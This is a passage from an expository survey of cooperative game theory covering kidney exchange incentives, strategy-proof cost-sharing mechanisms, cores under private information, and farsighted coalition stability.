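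With two-way swaps only, treating hospitals this well does not reduce the number of transplants, because patients who can all be treated under one plan can also all be treated under a plan with the most transplants. Hospitals may still gain by hiding pairs. *Mix and Match* (2010) reports a proof that no efficient, individually rational rule always makes it best for a hospital to enrol all its pairs. This fits Sonmez's result for traders who own several goods, although hospitals withhold pairs instead of misreporting rankings.

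Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, report that hospitals were already enrolling their hard-to-match pairs and keeping the easy-to-match ones. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, find that 62% of American kidney exchange transplants involved a patient and a donor from the same hospital. They estimate that fixing the market would add between 240 and 500 transplants a year to the existing 800 or so. Blocking explains only part of this loss, because hospitals also bear most of the testing and administrative costs of joining a national programme.

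Ashlagi and Roth show that guaranteeing each hospital what it could do alone loses few transplants in a large pool of moderately sized hospitals. They propose a bonus scheme, similar to a frequent-flyer programme, under which enrolling every pair is approximately an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues object that this could be inefficient in practice, because pairs arrive over time. They would give hospitals points for each submission roughly equal to its marginal contribution, the number of extra transplants it makes possible. Existing programmes instead reward a hospital according to how likely its own patient is to get a kidney. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest subsidies, or a legal duty to take part.

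### Sharing transplants among countries

Countries that pool their patients face the same problem, and several of them might leave together. Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2024), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, study the core when exchanges are two-way and each country wants as many transplants as possible for its own patients. If the core is non-empty, it contains a plan with the largest possible number of transplants, so stability does not require doing fewer. The core is never empty with two countries, but it can be with three. For a fixed number of countries, an algorithm can find a core plan, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

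Another approach gives each country a target number of transplants in each round, based for example on the Shapley value. A country that gets fewer than its target receives credit for later rounds. This lets the organisers choose a plan with the most transplants every time, but it works only if countries trust that the programme will continue.

Csáji and Nguyen (2026), in *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors*, propose a remedy for an empty core that works within a single round. They add altruistic donors, each of whom brings a kidney but no patient. An outside subsidy would not work here because money cannot replace a kidney. The number of donors needed grows in proportion to the market's size in the worst case, but only with its logarithm when compatibility is random.

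In simulations based on real patient data, Csáji and Nguyen found a plan with the most transplants that was also in the core in 1,439 of 1,440 markets. But when they chose plans by the kinds of priorities programmes use, such as favouring shorter cycles, some coalition could block the plan in up to 35% of markets. Adding at most three altruistic donors was enough to find a stable plan that did as well on those priorities. These donors have to register with the common programme, because a hospital or country that leaves can take its own donors with it.

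## Sharing the cost of a service

The strict core of a housing market contains a single allocation, but there are usually many ways to divide a cost that no group would object to. A rule that picks one of them can still give groups a reason to lie. Groups have no reason to lie if nobody's share of the cost ever rises when more people join.

### Shares that never rise

Suppose three airlines want to use an airport. Airline 1 needs a runway that costs 12, airline 2 needs a longer one that costs 20, and airline 3 needs the longest, which costs 33. The longest runway can serve all three airlines. The *cost function* C gives the lowest cost of serving each group, so C({1, 2}) = 20 and C({1, 2, 3}) = 33.

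A division of the cost passes the *stand-alone test* if no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. If the payments also add up to the total cost, the division is in the core of the cost game.

One natural method splits the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the airlines that need it. All three need the first stretch, which costs 12. Airlines 2 and 3 need the next, which costs 8, and only airline 3 needs the last, which costs 13.

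| Airlines using the runway | Cost | Airline 1 pays | Airline 2 pays | Airline 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 33 | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 6 | 14 | |
| 1 and 3 | 33 | 6 | | 27 |
| 2 and 3 | 33 | | 10 | 23 |
| Only one | 12, 20 or 33 | 12 | 20 | 33 |

These shares are *budget-balanced*, meaning that they add up to the cost in every group. They are also *cross-monotonic*, meaning that no airline's share rises when another joins. Cross-monotonicity is Sprumont's condition on payoffs, applied to costs.

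Budget-balanced, cross-monotonic shares always pass the stand-alone test. In any group T of users, each member pays at most what they would pay if only T used the service. Those amounts add up to C(T), so the members of T together pay at most C(T).

### Quote, drop and repeat

Moulin and Shenker turn such shares into a mechanism in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (working paper 1996, journal article 2001). Users report the most they would pay. The mechanism quotes each user their share of the cost of serving the whole group and drops everyone who reported less than their quote. It then quotes new shares to the remaining users, and repeats until no one is dropped. Quotes never fall from one round to the next, because the group only shrinks.

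The mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof. Suppose a coalition lies and no member ends up worse off. Let H be the set of users served under the honest reports, and L the set served under the lies.

1. If everyone in H and L used the service together, each of them would truly be willing to pay their share. Members of H accept their share in H, and their share in the larger group is no higher. Those who are only in L either reported honestly and accepted their share in L, or lied. The liars among them would have got nothing by being honest and are not worse off now, so they too value the service at their share in L or more.
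2. With honest reports, the mechanism therefore never drops any of these people. Until it dropped the first of them, all the others would still be present, so that person's quote would be no higher than a share they accept.
3. Everyone in L is therefore also in H. The liars who get the service share its cost with the same people as before or fewer, so they pay at least as much. No liar gains.

Moulin and Shenker also state a converse for submodular costs, where each user adds no more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one. A strongly group strategy-proof mechanism gives everyone the same payoffs as a quote-and-drop mechanism with cross-monotonic shares if it covers the cost exactly, never pays users, never charges them more than they reported, and lets anyone secure the service with a high enough report. Apart from ties, a mechanism that resists coordinated lies in this setting therefore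 also passes the stand-alone test.

### Where the shares come from

Submodular costs guarantee that suitable shares exist. The savings from sharing then form a supermodular game, so under the Shapley value no member's saving falls when others join, and no cost share rises. On the runway, the Shapley value splits the cost of each stretch equally among the airlines that need it, as in the table, because each of them is equally likely to be the first to arrive and pay for it.

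Moulin (1999), in *Incremental cost sharing*, studies an alternative in which users are put in a fixed order and each pays the cost they add. With the airlines in the order 1, 2, 3, the shares are 12, 8 and 13. These are also cross-monotonic, and a designer might prefer them if some users have a stronger claim to the service than others.

### An empty runway

Suppose the airlines value the runway at 5, 18 and 20 and report honestly. The mechanism quotes 4, 8 and 21, so airline 3 drops out. The new quotes are 6 and 14, so airline 1 drops out. Airline 2 would then have to pay 20 alone, so it drops out too. The airport builds nothing, although the runway is worth 43 to the airlines and costs 33.

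The three airlines could have built the runway together and paid 4, 12 and 17. This division passes the stand-alone test and leaves each airline better off, so the empty runway is outside the core of the game that counts values as well as costs. The mechanism cannot offer this division because its shares depend only on who uses the runway. If reporting a higher value raised an airline's share, the airline would have a reason to report a lower one.

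The airlines could still do better with a bribe. If airline 3 reported 21, all three would get the runway. Airline 3 would lose 1, while airline 1 would gain 1 and airline 2 would gain 10, so airline 2 could compensate airline 3.

*On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023) shows that a user can also get around the guarantee by using false names. Suppose a service costs 1 however many people use it. One person values it at slightly more than 1, and two others at slightly less than ⅓. If everyone reports honestly, the two others refuse to pay ⅓, and the first person pays the full 1. If the first person instead enters under two names, each reporting ¼, the mechanism charges each of the four names ¼, so the first person pays only ½. Mazorra also proves that if a mechanism resists false names, covers its cost and meets some mild conditions,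 the cost of service plus the value lost by excluded users can be at least (n + 1)/2 times the lowest possible with n users.

### Vickrey payments and the deficit

With the same reports, the Vickrey mechanism would give all three airlines the runway. Airline 1 pays nothing, because the other two would gain 5 with or without it. Airline 2 pays 8, because without it the others would build nothing, and with it they get a total value of 25 from a runway that costs 33. Airline 3 pays 13. The airport collects 21 and has to cover the other 12 from another source.

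Groups can increase the deficit by misreporting. If airline 3 reports 33 instead of 20, its payment stays at 13, but airline 2's falls from 8 to 0, and the deficit grows to 20. In another example from Moulin and Shenker, even the weak form of group strategy-proofness fails. A service costs 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three, and the users value it at 4, 1.2 and 1.2. With honest reports, only the first user gets the service and pays 3. If the other two both report 4, all three get it and pay 1 each. All three users gain, but the provider collects only 3 for a service that costs 6.

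Moulin and Shenker prove that every strategy-proof mechanism that always serves the efficient set, never pays users and never charges them more than the value they reported gives the same payoffs as Vickrey payments. A designer therefore cannot have efficiency, budget balance and truthfulness together, as Green, Kohlberg and Laffont showed in 1976. Roughgarden and Sundararajan note in *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* that relaxing efficiency and budget balance does not help much, because even for very simple costs, no strategy-proof mechanism that always recovers a fixed fraction of the cost can also guarantee a fixed fraction of the largest possible gain.

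### The smallest worst loss

A designer who insists on covering costs can still limit the loss. Whatever order the airlines might drop out in, if each one's value is just below the share it refuses, nobody gets the runway, and the loss is almost the sum of the refused shares minus the cost of 33.

With Shapley shares, the sum is 47 for every order, so the loss is always below 14. With the fixed-order shares, the sum ranges from 33 to 65, so the loss can approach 32. The average over all orders is 47 for every budget-balanced method, because the shares of any remaining group add up to its cost. So if a method's sums differ, at least one exceeds 47. Moulin and Shenker prove that only the Shapley value makes all the sums equal, so it has the smallest worst-case loss of any cross-monotonic method.

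On this runway, the largest Vickrey deficit is 20 and the largest Shapley loss is 14. With two or three users, the largest Shapley loss never exceeds the largest Vickrey deficit, but with more users it can. If a service costs the same however many people use it, the Vickrey deficit never exceeds that cost, while the Shapley loss can approach ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n times the cost, or 1.93 times for ten users. Moulin and Shenker still prefer mechanisms that cover their costs, because these mechanisms resist coalitions and let the designer choose among many sets of shares.

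*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) connects this loss to the core in a setting without money, such as research groups that share telescope data over many periods and spend artificial credits on access. If each group scales its reports so that its credits last to the end, running a truthful cost-sharing mechanism in every period leads to an equilibrium close to the core. The distance from the core is at most the worst loss of the one-period mechanism, measured as a multiple of the cost. For the Moulin–Shenker mechanism, this bound is the same ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n.

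### When costs are not submodular

Suppose a rehearsal room costs 10 and holds either one person or a singer with a pianist. One singer and two pianists need two rooms, which cost 20 in total. The singer could share a room with either pianist for 10, so each such pair can pay at most 10 under the stand-alone test. Each pianist must therefore pay 10 and the singer nothing.

Now suppose there are two singers and two pianists. Each of them is the only singer or the only pianist in some group of three, and pays nothing in that group. Cross-monotonic shares would therefore charge all four nothing, although their two rooms cost 20. Charging each of them 5 would pass the stand-alone test, so the core is non-empty here even though cross-monotonicity is impossible.

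A designer can keep cross-monotonicity by recovering only part of the cost from users. Immorlica and Sabharwal (2005), in *Cost Sharing Schemes*, explain why no such method can guarantee recovering more than half for costs of this kind. Suppose there are n singers and n pianists. Over all possible singer-pianist pairs, one side pays at most 5 on average. If it is the pianists, there is a singer with whom they would pay at most 5 on average. When that singer and all n pianists rent rooms, the cost is 10n. By cross-monotonicity, no pianist pays more than in a pair with that singer, and the singer pays at most 10. The users therefore pay at most 5n + 10, which is barely more than half the cost when n is large.

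*Facility location* is the problem of choosing which depots to open and which depot serves each town, given the opening costs and the distances. *Limitations of cross-monotonic cost-sharing schemes* (Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni, 2008) proves that cross-monotonic shares cannot guarantee recovery of more than a third of the cost for this problem, and a method by Martin Pál and Éva Tardos guarantees a third.

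The proof uses k districts with m towns each, where m is much larger than k. For every way of choosing one town from each district, there is a possible depot at distance 1 from the chosen towns and 3 from all the others. Opening a depot costs 3. Suppose all the towns in one district want service, along with one town from each other district. No depot is close to two towns in the same district, so serving this group costs about 3m. But any one town from the full district could share a single depot with the towns from the other districts for a total of k + 3, which is little more than 1 each if k is large. By cross-monotonicity, the m towns pay no more than this on average in the larger group, so the shares recover only about a third of the cost.

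A provider that has to cover its costs could triple the shares. The tripled shares would still be cross-monotonic, so coalitions would not gain by lying, but a group might pay up to three times its stand-alone cost. For some other problems, the recoverable fraction of the cost shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

### Offers made one at a time

The mechanisms in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms* (Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008) recover more of the cost by making offers one at a time in a chosen order. When a user refuses, that user leaves and a new round begins. Users later in the order had not yet received an offer in the round that ended, so their shares may fall, even though this violates cross-monotonicity. The shares of users earlier in the order must stay the same.

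Suppose the service is offered to pianist 1, then the singer, then pianist 2. Each pays the cost they add, so the payments cover the whole cost. If all three accept, their shares are 10, 0 and 10. If pianist 1 refuses, the singer's share becomes 10 and pianist 2's falls to 0. Pianist 2 cannot gain by exaggerating, because the offer of 10 comes only after pianist 1 has accepted.

The drawback is that the mechanism is only weakly group strategy-proof. Suppose pianist 1 values the room at exactly 10 and the singer values it at 12. Pianist 1 then loses nothing by refusing it, and the refusal saves pianist 2 the full 10.

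A fixed order like this can exclude many users who value the service, so Mehta and colleagues instead derive shares and offer times from approximation algorithms. Their mechanism for facility location recovers at least 62% of the cost. *Strategyproof cost-sharing mechanisms for set cover and facility location games*, an earlier paper by Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani, gives a mechanism that recovers at least 54% with charges that pass the stand-alone test. Under both mechanisms, the users together never pay more than the lowest cost of serving them.

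## Private information, effects on outsiders, and foresight

A group must know its stand-alone cost to compare it with its charges. The comparison also assumes that this cost does not depend on what outsiders do, and that nobody responds when the group leaves. Every use of the core so far has relied on these assumptions.

### An offer that gives its maker away

Two people each hold an envelope of money and have looked only inside their own. Four cases are equally likely.

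| Case | Person 1 holds | Person 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 |
| 2 | $4 | $2 |
| 3 | $4 | $8 |
| 4 | $16 | $8 |

In case 3, person 1 sees $4 and expects $5 on average from a swap, because the other envelope holds $2 or $8. Person 2 sees $8 and expects $10, because the other holds $4 or $16. By these estimates, both would gain from swapping, so they appear to block the outcome in which they keep their own envelopes. But person 1 would never offer to swap $16 for $8, so person 2 can infer from the offer that person 1 holds $4, and refuses.

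Lee and Volij (1997), in *The Core of Economies with Asymmetric Information*, use this example to criticise definitions of blocking that ignore what members learn from one another's consent. Wilson (1978), in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, had already proposed two definitions that avoid the problem. In the *coarse core*, members share no information and can block only if it is common knowledge among them that each expects to gain, meaning that all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. In the *fine core*, members may pool what they know before deciding. The swap fails the coarse test because in case 3 person 2 cannot rule out case 4, in which person 1 would lose. It also fails the fine test, because person 2 would refuse if they opened both envelopes.

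### Communication that destroys insurance

Pooling information gives coalitions more ways to block, so the fine core is never larger than the coarse core. Wilson proved that the coarse core is non-empty under standard assumptions but found examples in which the fine core is empty. In one example, which Lee and Volij reproduce, three traders will receive amounts that depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

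| State | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Each trader knows in advance only whether their own amount will be 5. They dislike risk, and value an equal chance of 1 or 3 about as much as a certain 1.73. They can all gain from a deal that gives 5.2 to whoever would have had 5 and 1.9 to each of the others.

Suppose the state is a, and trader 1 tells trader 2 this. Together they will have 8, but the insurance deal gives them only 7.1, so they can leave and take 5.5 and 2.5. Any two traders can learn the state by pooling what they know, and pairs can then block every division except no trade. All three traders prefer the insurance deal to no trade, so the fine core is empty.

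Wilson assumes that everyone can verify the true state when they settle their contracts. Without this assumption, trader 2 has no reason to believe trader 1's claim that the state is a. In state c, trader 1 would also want to make this claim, leave with trader 2 and collect ½, ending up with 3.5 instead of 1.9. Trader 2 cannot tell a from c and would end up with ½ in state c. While all three traders stay together, any two can expose a lie by the third, but once traders 1 and 2 leave trader 3 behind, nobody can check trader 1's claim.

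### Plans that keep members honest

If nobody can verify private information, a coalition's plan must be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that no member gains by misreporting what they know while the others are honest. The whole group's plan must meet the same condition.

The incentive-compatible fine core can be empty even with one buyer and one seller. Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, explain that two people who pool their information can block any inefficient outcome. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, there may be no efficient incentive-compatible plan.

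The incentive-compatible coarse core is non-empty for two people in well-behaved economies, but Vohra (1997), in *Incomplete Information, Incentive Compatibility and the Core*, showed that it can be empty with more than two. The existence proof for markets averages the bundles a trader receives under different coalitions' plans. Averaging can remove a risk that had made lying unattractive, so a risk-averse trader who is honest under each plan may lie under the average. When payoffs are linear in the goods, averaging preserves honesty and the core is non-empty.

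The incentive-compatible core can be empty even when people make agreements before anyone has private information. Forges, Mertens and Vohra found an economy where this happens even though coalitions may use random plans. *Incentives and the core of an exchange economy* (Forges, Minelli and Vohra, 2001) surveys agreements made before and after people learn their information.

Myerson (2007), in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, restores existence of the core by having a mediator organise the block and choose its members at random. His proof requires independent private information, side payments and a version of balancedness. Money has to balance only on average, and preventing a block may require offering severance payments.

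### What the seller learns from a price

Dutta and Vohra let a coalition use exactly the information its members can infer from the proposal. In their *credible core*, a block counts only if it benefits everyone it is meant for and nobody with different information would gain by pretending to be one of them.

One of their examples is an auction. The seller has an item that buyer 1 values at 10 or 5 and buyer 2 at 6 or 1, with all combinations equally likely. Suppose the mechanism gives buyer 1 the item whenever buyer 1's value is 10. Buyer 1 then pays 6 or 5, depending on buyer 2's value. When buyer 1 pays 6, buyer 2 receives 1 of it, so the seller always keeps 5. When buyer 1's value is 5, the item goes to the buyer who values it more, who pays their full value.

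The seller accepts an offer of 5.10 from buyer 1, even though the mechanism brings in 5.25 on average. A buyer with a value of 5 would never offer 5.10, so the seller can infer that buyer 1's value is 10 and that the mechanism would bring in only 5. Buyer 1 pays 5.10 instead of an average of 5.50. The original outcome is in the coarse core, because buyer 1 could not share the gain with a value of 5, but it is not in the credible core. Under an ordinary second-price auction, the outcome is in the credible core.

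A reply can also reveal information. Suppose that Rosa has two left gloves, and Sven has either a matching pair or two right gloves, but Rosa doesn't know which. She can safely offer to swap a left glove for a right one, because Sven will accept only if he has two right gloves. Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano (2022) model proposals and replies of this kind in *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability*. They find that inefficient outcomes can persist, because people may reject a good offer if they suspect the worst of the person making it.

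In *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, Serrano and Vohra (2005) treat a block as a vote in which the coalition's members choose between the current outcome and an alternative. The outcomes that survive every such vote form the fine core if information eventually becomes public and the credible core if it does not.

### Matching when firms cannot see workers' skills

In matching markets, people can also learn from offers that nobody makes. Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2013), in *Stable Matching with Incomplete Information*, give an example with three firms and three workers. The workers' skills are 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order, and each firm knows only its own worker's skill. Before wages, the worker and the firm in a match each receive the worker's skill times the firm's quality. A negative wage means that the worker pays the firm.

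| Worker | Skill | Firm and quality | Wage | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 1 | A, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Jon | 3 | B, 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Tara | 2 | C, 5 | −4 | 6 | 14 |

Tara could move to firm B and pay it 1. She would get 7 and the firm 9, so both would gain. But firm B knows only that Tara's skill is 1 or 2. If it were 1, firm B would get 5 instead of its current 8, and Tara would still want to move, so the firm can't infer her skill from her willingness to move.

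Firm B can learn more from the other firms' behavior. If Tara's skill were 1, firm C would know it and could infer that Ida's skill was at least 2. Firm C could then hire Ida at a wage of 0 and get at least 10 instead of 9, and Ida would gain too. Because firm C has not hired Ida, Tara's skill must be 2, and firm B can hire her safely. The matching is therefore unstable.

Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition. They discard every outcome that some pair would block under any belief the firm could reasonably hold, use the remaining outcomes to narrow the firms' beliefs, and repeat. Some outcome always survives, because every matching that is stable under full information survives. If payoffs rise with worker skill and firm quality, and skill matters more at better firms, every surviving matching is efficient, though wages may differ from those under full information. But checking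 pairs may no longer be enough to find the core, because several firms could pool what they know about their workers.

*Matching with Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2023) describes later work that gives firms explicit probabilities instead of a set of possible beliefs. In *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025), a pair can test each other before leaving, and the stable outcomes approach those under full information as tests become perfect and free. *Lone Wolves and Lattices in Bayesian Matching with Transfers* (2026) points out that two stable outcomes may match different people if firms know different things in each.

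A clearinghouse cannot always avoid these problems by collecting rankings. Liu reports Roth's 1989 proof that, when preferences are private, no mechanism can in general guarantee that its equilibrium matchings would be stable under full information.

### What a coalition earns when outsiders can hurt it

A coalition's worth may depend on what everyone else does, and researchers use several assumptions about outsiders.

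- The *alpha* worth is the most that a coalition can guarantee itself if outsiders see its plan and then do their worst.
- The *beta* worth is the least that outsiders can hold it to if they have to act first.
- The *gamma* worth is what it earns when its members maximise their total payoff and each outsider acts alone in their own interest.

Suppose a coalition and an outsider each choose left or right, and the coalition gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. If neither side randomises, the coalition's alpha worth is 0 and its beta worth is 1. Each definition of worth has its own core.

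In a 1969 paper, Shapley and Shubik described a game in which n neighbours each have a bag of garbage to dump in somebody's yard. Every bag in a yard costs its owner 1. A coalition S with fewer than n members dumps its bags on the outsiders, who can dump all of theirs on S, so both its alpha and beta worths are

v(S) = −(n − |S|).

Here |S| is the number of members. All n neighbours together have nowhere else to dump, so v(N) = −n.

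Any n − 1 neighbours can limit their joint loss to 1, so a core division must leave the remaining neighbour with at least n − 1 of the total loss of n. This applies to every neighbour, so their losses would add up to at least n(n − 1). The core is therefore empty whenever n is above 2, because n(n − 1) is then more than n. With three neighbours, each loses 1 if they all agree to keep their own bags, but any two could leave the agreement, dump on the third and lose only ½ each. The gamma core is empty too, because a single outsider does best by dumping on the others.

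In other games the choice of assumption matters more. Suppose three firms can produce at no cost and the market price is 12 minus their total output. They earn 36 in total if they act as one firm.

| What outsiders do | One firm can earn | Two firms can earn | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the market (alpha and beta) | 0 | 0 | Every division of 36 without negative payoffs |
| Each maximise their own profit (gamma) | 9 | 16 | Every division with at least 9 for each firm |
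| Stay together and maximise their joint profit | 16 | 16 | Empty |

The alpha core is large because it assumes that outsiders would give up profits to punish a firm for leaving. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens introduced the gamma version in 1997 for pollution agreements between countries. It rules out such threats but assumes that the outsiders' agreement collapses when somebody leaves. If the other two firms stayed together instead, each firm would want 16 to stay, or 48 in total, and only 36 is available.

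A *partition function* gives a coalition's worth for every way the outsiders might group themselves, which avoids having to choose one assumption. *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) notes that research on private information has mostly ignored the effects of outsiders' actions. The auctions in earlier sections also leave out these effects, because a bidder there does not care which rival wins.

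### Blocks that others may overturn

Outsiders may also try to stop a coalition from leaving. In the three-player game with a = 70, for example, players 2 and 3 can block (60, 30, 30), so player 1 has a reason to offer one of them a better deal before they leave. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, concludes that a bargaining procedure yields exactly the core only if it limits what outsiders can do or ensures that a coalition's departure does not harm them.

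John Harsanyi objected in 1974 that a coalition should also consider what happens after its first move. In the first section's example where each pair can earn the full 120, player 1 left (60, 60, 0) for player 3's offer of 76, then got nothing when players 2 and 3 made their own deal. If player 1 expects this, they will refuse the 76.

Debraj Ray showed in 1989 that the core stays the same if blocks must be credible, meaning that no smaller group within the blocking coalition can credibly break away in turn. If a division is blocked, some blocking coalition contains no smaller blocking coalition. If a subgroup of that coalition could improve on the new deal, its members would also do better than under the original division, so the subgroup would block the original division too, which is a contradiction. The new deal is therefore credible, and every division outside the core faces a credible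 block. Ray's condition is separate from the credible core of Dutta and Vohra, which concerns information.

Ray's result does not settle the example, because the threat to player 1 comes from player 2, who is not part of the new deal. Harsanyi himself proposed comparing outcomes through chains of moves by any coalitions. One outcome *farsightedly dominates* another if such a chain leads from the second to the first and every coalition that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it leaves. No outcome in a *farsighted stable set* farsightedly dominates another in the set, and every outcome outside the set is farsightedly dominated by one inside.

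When each pair can earn 120, the divisions (60, 60, 0), (60, 0, 60) and (0, 60, 60) form such a set, although the core is empty. Any other division of the 120 gives two players less than 60 each, and those two can leave and take 60 each. Only the player with nothing would gain from a move to another division in the set, and that player cannot earn anything alone.

Harsanyi's version of the farsighted stable set lets a departing coalition decide how the people it leaves behind divide their payoff. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra removed this power in 2015. They proved that a core division forms a farsighted stable set by itself if it gives every coalition smaller than the whole group strictly more than its worth. For example, if three players can earn 120 together and each pair can earn 70, the division (40, 40, 40) qualifies because it gives each pair 80.

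So a farsighted player may leave even when the agreed division is in the core. Suppose the players have agreed on (45, 45, 30), which no coalition can block. Player 3 leaves and temporarily earns nothing. The other two have only 70 to share, so at least one of them gets 35 or less and leaves too. All three then have nothing, and they reunite at (40, 40, 40). Ray's credibility condition does not account for this route, because player 3 accepts a loss at first and relies on what an outsider does next.

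The chain depends on each player trusting the others to make the expected moves, even when those others would gain more from a different move. In 2019, Ray and Vohra added the requirement that no coalition along the way could do better by moving elsewhere. They showed that many, but not all, farsighted stable sets meet this requirement.
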